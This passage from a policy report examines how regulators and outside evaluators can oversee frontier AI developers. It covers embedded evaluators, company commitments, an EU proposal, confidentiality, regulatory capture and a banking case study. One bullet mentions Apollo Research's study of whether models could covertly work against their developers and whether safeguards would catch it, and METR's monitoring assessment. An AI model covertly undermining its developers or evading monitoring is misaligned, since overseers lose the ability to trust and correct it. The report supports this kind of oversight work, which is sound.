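| When should assessments happen? | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | Where continuous presence is not yet possible, on a schedule and after certain events |
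| What should the agreement cover? | Access, security, independence, legal protection | All four, agreed beforehand |
| What should the public learn? | Nothing, that an assessment took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who should hear about serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior safety employee, the board, or a government body | The safety employee first, then the board or a similar body |

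The main argument for a continuous presence is that a developer's internal systems change quickly. Staff give models new tools, adjust the monitoring and introduce new ways of working, so a finding from March may no longer be true in June. Evaluators who stay can follow a problem until the company has fixed it, then check whether the fix still works after the next change. They also avoid having to renegotiate access and relearn the systems for each visit. The main drawbacks are that a continuous presence constantly requires scarce experts and that evaluators may grow too close to the company. A fixed visit is easier to plan, but it can end before the evaluators have answered their questions, as nearly happened at OpenAI.

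Assessments triggered by events have the same weakness as extra meetings, because both depend on the company to report what only it can see. Unannounced visits avoid this weakness and are common in food hygiene and international nuclear safeguards. They would be harder to arrange at an AI developer, because the company may need time to vet visitors and set up devices for them.

The company would provide relevant information by default and give a reason for each refusal. Evaluators could then check what staff say against documents and systems, which an official in a meeting cannot easily do. The quarterly reports would match the default schedule for internal risk summaries under California's SB 53. A regulator that meets each developer four times a year could read the latest report before each meeting and ask Calder why it had rejected a recommendation.

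Charnock and colleagues leave government bodies out of their recommended starting point for handling serious concerns. They list reporting to one as a high-priority extension, for cases in which the board and other safeguards have failed. They expect this to be hard to arrange while participation is voluntary, because developers may let fewer people in if an evaluator can report them. Under the starting arrangement, a regulator might therefore first learn of a serious problem from the public report. Charnock and colleagues leave open which concerns are serious enough to pass on, and suggest further work on the composition of evaluation teams.

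Much of the plan is untested. When it was published, nobody had tried a continuous assessment at a frontier developer, and Charnock and colleagues knew of no trial that covered agents' permissions and security controls. Their examples from other industries are encouraging, but those inspectors, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants, work for the government and the company cannot send them away. American slaughterhouses cannot process animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps staff at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. The examples therefore support a continuous presence backed by law more strongly than one that depends on a contract.

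### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised

In September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting an outside review team with ongoing access. He promised the team desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk assessors. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, according to Charnock and colleagues.

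OpenAI has since signed agreements with four organisations, as reported in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.
- METR will carry out two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards).
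- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will work at OpenAI to analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of the company's researchers.

Depending on the assessment, these organisations may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and intermediate versions of models, and talk to the engineers responsible, which would tell them far more than officials learn in a meeting. But OpenAI describes the work as a first phase and promises further "embedded engagements", so it is unclear how much of it amounts to a continuous presence. Goodfire's role also sounds more like a research partner's than an inspector's.

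Both companies made these promises voluntarily and can narrow or withdraw them. OpenAI also tied its agreements to the White House accord of September 2026, which is voluntary too. Martino Lena points out that a few days before Amodei's announcement, Anthropic had withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from pre-release testing by the UK AI Security Institute. She accepts that the company may have made both decisions in good faith, but argues that a regulator should not have to rely on luck for such choices to favour safety.

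### Hungary's proposal

An informal discussion paper that Hungary published in October 2026 proposes putting EU safety teams inside frontier developers. Hungary wants governments to make such access compulsory. The news outlet Rapporteur first reported the proposal in an exclusive, which Martino Lena links to.

On 1 December, the Hungarian technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, said a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts could join a developer's work during development and testing to assess the risks, according to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026). If necessary, the team could slow or stop the development of a model it considered dangerous. Tanács argued that companies' voluntary promises were not enough.

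Two accounts of the paper, both relaying Politico, differ on who would do the work. Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic* describes a mandatory presence of independent evaluators in developers' laboratories. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* mentions independent evaluators whom the authorities would vet and give security clearance in advance. The difference matters because an EU official and a private expert with a security clearance would have different employers and probably different powers.

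The plan goes well beyond current law. The Commission can use interim measures to keep a model off the European market, but the implementing regulation does not mention stopping its development. The AI Act's reach over unreleased models is also disputed, so the EU would probably need new legislation. It would also need the consent of developers or their home governments to place people in offices outside Europe, though it could make market access conditional on that consent.

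Staffing would also be difficult. The AI Office's safety unit had more than 40 people in 2026, most with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe. The US nuclear regulator places two people at each plant it oversees. To do the same at six developers, the AI Office would need 12 of its staff, plus others to cover for illness or a serious incident.

Other member states supported parts of the idea. Finland and Estonia called for an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. Several participants at the ministers' meeting on 1 December wanted stronger international cooperation on AI safety, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. None of these accounts reports a decision to create the team.

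### Officials or independent evaluators

Officials have stronger legal powers than independent evaluators, who have only the rights in their contracts. The Commission can demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses. METR (2026) disclosed that it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what it published. Evaluators can sometimes negotiate better terms. None of the four developers that answered METR's questionnaire could veto the resulting report.

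Independent evaluators currently have the better record of working inside developers, since they carried out both pilots. Government institutes also have skilled testers, but the AI Office has a smaller technical staff than the British institute and has not yet shown publicly what it can do inside a company. Neither group has many people to spare, so evaluators who move into a developer's offices will have less time to test other models before release.

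Independence is harder to judge. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its findings, even if the company pays it nothing. Under minimum conditions set by the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, evaluators doing embedded work keep full control of their reports, disclose conflicts of interest, and accept no payment that depends on the result. Officials do not need an invitation from the developer, but they depend on politicians. The US government's AI testing body had no head in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Washington AI-biztonság felügyeletével foglalkozó kormányzati szerve vezető nélkül maradt* (2026).

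Musk suggested that rival developers test one another's models before release. They have the skill, but they also have the strongest reason to exaggerate a competitor's faults, and they would learn the information that confidential monitoring is meant to keep from them.

Developers often seem more willing to let in people who cannot punish them. For example, OpenAI was among the first companies to sign voluntary agreements with the American and British testing bodies, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI*. Anthropic's refusal over Mythos 5.1 is an exception.

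The Commission could appoint private experts as independent evaluators under Article 92. Its legal powers would back their access, and the company could not choose them or control their report. But METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire have agreements with OpenAI that would probably count against them when the Commission assesses their independence, so the evaluators with the most experience inside developers may find it hardest to qualify.

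More simply, the AI Office could ask a developer for the full version of an evaluator's findings. Evaluators normally give this to the company before publication, and the Commission could demand it through a request for information if it needs the findings to assess compliance. Officials would get evidence the company did not write, without placing anyone inside the company. But if they asked every time, developers might agree to fewer assessments or ask evaluators to put less in writing. To reduce this risk, the office could limit its requests to serious incidents and findings the company has left unresolved, and tell developers so before an assessment begins.

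## Public accountability for a private process

Suppose the AI Office checks everything Calder tells it, finds a weak safeguard and gets the company to fix it before release. Outsiders would see a product launch and no fine, just as they would if officials had missed the weakness or had noticed it and let it pass. For the same reason, outsiders cannot tell whether the developers that received no written request on safety from the Commission in August 2026 deserved to avoid one.

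### The case against private meetings

Confidentiality can shield officials from scrutiny as well as protect companies' secrets. Imagine that Calder reports Model A's unexpected hacking ability at a meeting in April, the AI Office does nothing, and the model breaks into a hospital's network in the autumn. The public would want to know what officials heard in April. But the record of that meeting also contains Calder's compute plan, so the office would have a lawful reason to withhold it and could use that reason to hide its own mistake.

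People who ask governments for such records often get little. Vidal (2025), writing for the non-profit The Good Lobby, describes more than a year of requests to seven European governments for records of their meetings with large technology companies about AI. Some ministries sent pages with almost everything blacked out. Spain's ministry treated its minutes as internal notes, and Denmark's claimed that nobody had taken any. Vidal found the EU institutions relatively open. These meetings were about policy, however, and companies reveal fewer secrets in them than they do to a supervisor.

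The Commission has resisted disclosing documents from its supervisory work. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, criticised it for refusing to release a report on how the platform X complies with the EU's Digital Services Act. According to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*, she challenged its use of "a general presumption of non-disclosure". The Commission did not follow her recommendation to reconsider, and she cannot force it to. Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* warns that institutions can now withhold entire classes of documents without justifying each refusal. The Commission could easily treat its files on AI developers as one such class.

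Companies with good access may also use it to obtain more secrecy. Microsoft and the trade association DigitalEurope proposed identical amendments to make information about individual data centres confidential, and AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* reports that the Commission copied them into its rules. The case concerns energy use rather than model safety, but it involves the same institution and some of the same companies.

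### The unpublished American framework

In early August 2026, the White House briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and a few other companies on its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, and told them it would not publish the text. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that critics attacked the decision from opposite directions. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that a rulebook for protecting the public cannot work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

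Smaller companies had a more practical complaint. Semafor reported in *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* that people in the industry feared firms left out of the briefing might not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it. Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the largest developers could plan around the rules while everyone else had to guess.

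The framework could help or hurt open-weight developers, which publish their models' weights for anyone to run. Nolan's sources suggested that it excluded these models, which would spare their developers a review of up to 30 days. But customers might then prefer closed models that the government had reviewed. The exclusion would also leave the leading Chinese open-weight models unexamined, although they are among the models that worry Washington most.

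In September, more than two dozen organisations from left and right asked for publication of the White House AI framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). They warned that the lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust, and they wanted Congress to have the full text while it was considering AI legislation (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*). Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

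Two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal, then asked how much the industry had influenced the framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). Their letter relies on press accounts (李, *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策*). A draft from May would have required a 60-day government evaluation and let the government block a dangerous model. After executives from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected, the review became voluntary. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk reportedly also complained to President Trump, and the testing period fell from 90 days to 30.

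If these accounts are right, a handful of companies had a weaker rule within weeks. The order of events does not prove that the companies caused the change, because Trump had himself said he did not want the government to slow innovation. The senators asked for the drafts and meeting records, which could settle the question.

The White House did not answer Semafor's question about its reasons for secrecy. Sam Altman, whose company had submitted its Astra model for review, called the process "productive". A columnist defended the secrecy more fully in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, arguing that nobody yet has a reliable safety test to hide, and that the review mainly gives the government early notice of new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway.

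This is a good reason to hide test methods and results, but not the criteria for selecting which models the government reviews. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) notes that for decades the US government has published export control thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, so that companies could work out their obligations, while keeping its assessment methods classified.

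The criticism has less force in the EU, where the AI Act, the Code of Practice and the rules on evaluations are public. A small developer can read them, but it cannot hear how the AI Office interprets them in private meetings with other companies. If officials tell Calder that it has to monitor only half of its agents' activity, Calder has guidance that its smaller competitors lack. The office should publish any interpretation that others could rely on, without naming the company that asked. Written guidance can also be unclear. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* records that the Ombudswoman took up a complaint from a member of the European Parliament about possible discrepancies between the Act and the Code.

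### Access during the drafting of the EU Code

*Coded for Privileged Access*, a 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, found that the AI Office had approved nearly 400 organisations to take part in drafting the Code of Practice, but only model providers were invited to separate workshops with the experts who chaired the working groups. Fifteen American companies made up almost half of the invited firms.

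The other 350 or so organisations mostly took part in large online meetings. They submitted questions in advance, voted for one another's questions and reacted with emojis, but could not unmute themselves. Sources told the investigators that the promised minutes of the provider workshops never reached the other participants. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. According to one participant, officials told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

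Google complained to the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. Google's complaint and the opposite one can both be true, since the companies were outnumbered in the big meetings but had more direct access to the people writing the text. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and said all participants had the same opportunities (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). His answer doesn't explain why only providers had their own workshops for most of the process. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain gave the investigators a better defence. He said the AI Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society, so letting it in while giving providers direct access could be seen as a compromise.

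The evidence that the workshops changed the text is weaker. Google and Microsoft had argued, in identical words, that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should not be among the risks every signatory had to assess, and the third draft made assessing it optional. But they made the argument in papers they sent to member states, which they could have done without any workshop. The investigation came from two organisations that campaign against corporate lobbying, and several of their sources were anonymous. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) also accuses the Commission of giving a few leading American firms privileged access near the end of the drafting.

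*Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the two groups also complained to the Ombudsman about commercial ties between model providers and the consultancies that helped the AI Office organise the drafting. One consultancy, Wavestone, won a partner award from Microsoft in late 2024, while it was working on the Code. An expert on public management told the investigators that such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest. The question also matters for monitoring, because the AI Office has sought outside contractors to help it monitor compliance, in a tender worth about €9 million (Future of Life Institute, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*).

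### Which channels of capture private meetings open

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts, mostly American, in early 2024 about how companies influence regulation. They define capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence through a particular mechanism. Under this definition, a meeting at which a company persuades officials of something true and useful is not capture.

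The table shows in how many of the 17 interviews the interviewees treated each channel as important. The last column is a judgement about bilateral monitoring, which the study did not cover.

| Channel | Interviews | Do regular private meetings open it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: deciding which problems and standards people discuss | 15 | Yes, because the company can present its own practices as normal |
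| Advocacy: arguing directly for a policy | 13 | Yes, and critics are not there to reply |
| Academic capture: funding and steering research | 10 | No |
| Information management: withholding or selecting facts | 9 | Yes, unless officials check |
| Status: deference to technical or famous people | 7 | Yes, especially if officials know less than the engineers |
| Media capture | 7 | No |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Hardly, because most of this goes to politicians |
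| Information overload: sending more than officials can read | 1 | Somewhat |
| Procedural obstruction: delaying formal processes | 1 | Somewhat, if talks become a way to put off a formal request |

The greatest danger in a private meeting is probably that the company sets the agenda. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to fight in the "technical weeds", where they have more data than anyone else. An official could spend an hour with Calder discussing how to measure a safeguard and never ask whether the model should have that ability at all. Records checks and interviews can reveal withheld facts, but they do little to correct a discussion that started from the wrong question. Outsiders with different priorities are more likely to notice that the discussion started in the wrong place.

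Even if everything said in the meetings were published, a company could still fund university research, run a media campaign or lobby ministers. Private meetings therefore can't be blamed for all of the industry's influence, and good rules for them can't be relied on to prevent capture.

Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was already captured. They worried more about weak rules than about rules that shut out competitors, a concern that came up in only three interviews. At the time, the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU were not yet enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI, so the study could not observe how their supervisors and companies behave in regular contact.

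### Remedies that keep the secrets

A regulator can show outsiders a good deal about its own work without revealing a developer's.

| Remedy | What it can reveal | What has to stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Register of meetings | Companies, regular dates, ranks of participants, broad subject | Detailed agendas, prompt dates of extra meetings |
| Anonymised summaries | Common weaknesses and what the regulator expects | Names, exact figures, methods |
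| Statistics | Questions asked, concerns resolved, age of the rest | Any figure that points to one company |
| Delayed publication | What officials knew and when | Unrepaired flaws, methods that are still valuable |
| Confidential report to a parliamentary committee | Named cases, to a few elected members | Training methods, instructions for attacks |
| Auditor with full access | A public judgement on the regulator's work | The files behind it |
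| Duty to warn | The danger and how to avoid it | How to exploit it |

The register is the cheapest remedy and has a precedent in Brussels. The anti-corruption group Transparency International EU runs a lobbying-tracking website that now includes the Commission's management-level lobby meetings (Kergueno, 2025, *New data, more corporate access?*). The dates of supervisory meetings need more care, because an extra meeting with Calder in late April could lead its rival Morrow to guess that something had surprised Calder during training. The AI Office could publish the regular meetings at once and the extra ones a year later. A register would show unequal access, but not whether officials asked good questions.

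Anonymised summaries would give more detail about substance and help developers that have no regular meetings. For example, the AI Office could write that several companies had failed to review safety alerts at weekends and that it expects them to review alerts then. Readers will try to guess the names, so the summaries should cover at least three companies and a period long enough to make this difficult.

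The most useful statistic is how long the regulator's concerns stay unresolved. The regulator could report, for example, that it raised 60 concerns in a year, that developers resolved 45, and that five had been open for more than six months. Officials could improve these figures by raising trivial concerns or closing difficult ones early. To make that harder, a concern should count as resolved only when an official has seen evidence that the fix works. De Mooy proposes similar yearly figures for the American reviews, covering how many models the government examined, how long it took and what it decided.

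Delayed publication would let historians and journalists compare what officials knew with what they did. If secrets lose half their value every four months, as assumed for cooling-off periods, about 2% of it remains after two years. The US Federal Reserve publishes the transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after about five years. Publication this late can't prevent the harm in question, but officials who expect eventual publication have a reason to take warnings seriously. They also have a reason to write less down, so the regulator should keep its rule that every meeting needs a record.

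A parliamentary committee can learn about problems while there is still time to act. EU banking law offers a model. It requires the head of bank supervision at the European Central Bank to hold confidential talks, on request, with the leaders of the responsible European Parliament committee. For AI, the committee should automatically receive the oldest unresolved concerns, with the companies' names, because its members can't ask about problems they don't know about.

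However, a closed committee could itself lack public accountability, the problem it is meant to solve. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, criticise nine private forums on AI that the US Senate held in 2023, where technology executives spoke to senators without press or public present. They argue that the secrecy helped cause later bills to fail, because few people understood the proposals. Many bills fail for other reasons. Even so, the committee should at least publish how often it met and whether it was satisfied with the answers it received.

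An auditor could read the meeting records, choose cases without the regulator's help and publish a conclusion. In the EU, one candidate is the European Court of Auditors, which has a treaty right to the documents it needs from the Commission. The court would need AI specialists, who would learn the secrets of every developer and therefore need strict cooling-off rules. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, American companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 to monitor the safety of their models. Those auditors would not fill this role because their task does not include examining the government.

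De Mooy also proposes that, if the American reviewing body failed to report, it would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and its authority would eventually expire unless legislators renewed it. Automatic expiry would be dangerous in the EU, since developers could benefit from the regulator's failure.

The regulator should have to warn the public when a danger is serious, the company hasn't removed it in time, and people could protect themselves if they knew. Officials could then tell hospitals to disconnect a product without explaining how an attacker would use it. Under Article 78 of the AI Act, confidentiality does not override the authorities' duties to issue warnings, but officials still have to decide when a danger is serious enough, and they may hesitate for fear of a false alarm. If they decide against a warning, they should record the reason and send it to the auditor,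 so that the decision isn't recorded only in the company's confidential file.

### A test case from banking

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed on 10 March 2023, and its supervisors had known about many of its weaknesses for more than a year. The Federal Reserve examined its own conduct in *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). Because American bank supervision is confidential, the public learned most of the following only from that review.

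| Date | What supervisors found or did | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Six findings on liquidity, the bank's ability to pay out withdrawals | The bank had roughly tripled in size in two years |
| May 2022 | Three findings on the board, risk management and internal audit | Nothing about the findings |
| August 2022 | Lower ratings for management, and a plan for a non-public enforcement agreement | Nothing about the ratings or the plan |
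| November 2022 | A warning to the bank about its interest-rate models | Accounts with unrealised losses on bonds about as large as the bank's equity |
| March 2023 | 31 findings still open, about three times the average for similar banks | A run in which customers withdrew about $42 billion in one day |

The bank failed about seven months after supervisors had planned the enforcement agreement, which was still unfinished. The review concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was, and had not done enough to make it fix the problems they found. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting. Such pressure can make a regulator lenient without any favour or bribe, and outsiders had little chance of seeing it.

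A register of meetings would have changed nothing, because supervisors were in regular contact with the bank. The Federal Reserve already published the number of open findings for whole groups of banks, but a total cannot show that one bank has three times as many as its peers. Publishing the range, or the number of banks with more than 25 open findings, might have prompted a question from Congress, but a two-year delay in publication would have been too long.

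In the autumn of 2022, a confidential committee could have asked why the agreement was taking so long. It might not have pressed for tougher action, though, since Congress had loosened the rules for banks of this size in 2018. A public warning would have been the worst choice, because it could have started the run it was meant to prevent. Public warnings suit AI better in this respect, as a dangerous model does not become more dangerous when customers stop using it.

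An auditor with full access would have had the best chance. If it had selected fast-growing banks with many open findings, it would probably have reached SVB in 2022 and found an unfinished enforcement agreement. The central bank's inspector general investigated only after the bank failed, when the law required a review because of the size of the loss. Regulators can also fail to act on early advice. In 2011 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that bank regulators consider triggers for early action based on more than a bank's capital, but their framework still had no such triggers in 2023.

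Outsiders also failed to act on what they could see. SVB's published accounts showed its bond losses for months before most depositors reacted. AI developers publish nothing as standardised as a bank's accounts, so outsiders would depend even more on what the regulator tells them.

The SVB case suggests that an AI regulator should have an auditor who starts work before anything goes wrong and receives cases automatically. For example, if Calder misses a deadline twice and a manager decides not to send a formal request, the auditor should receive the file and the manager's reasons within a month.
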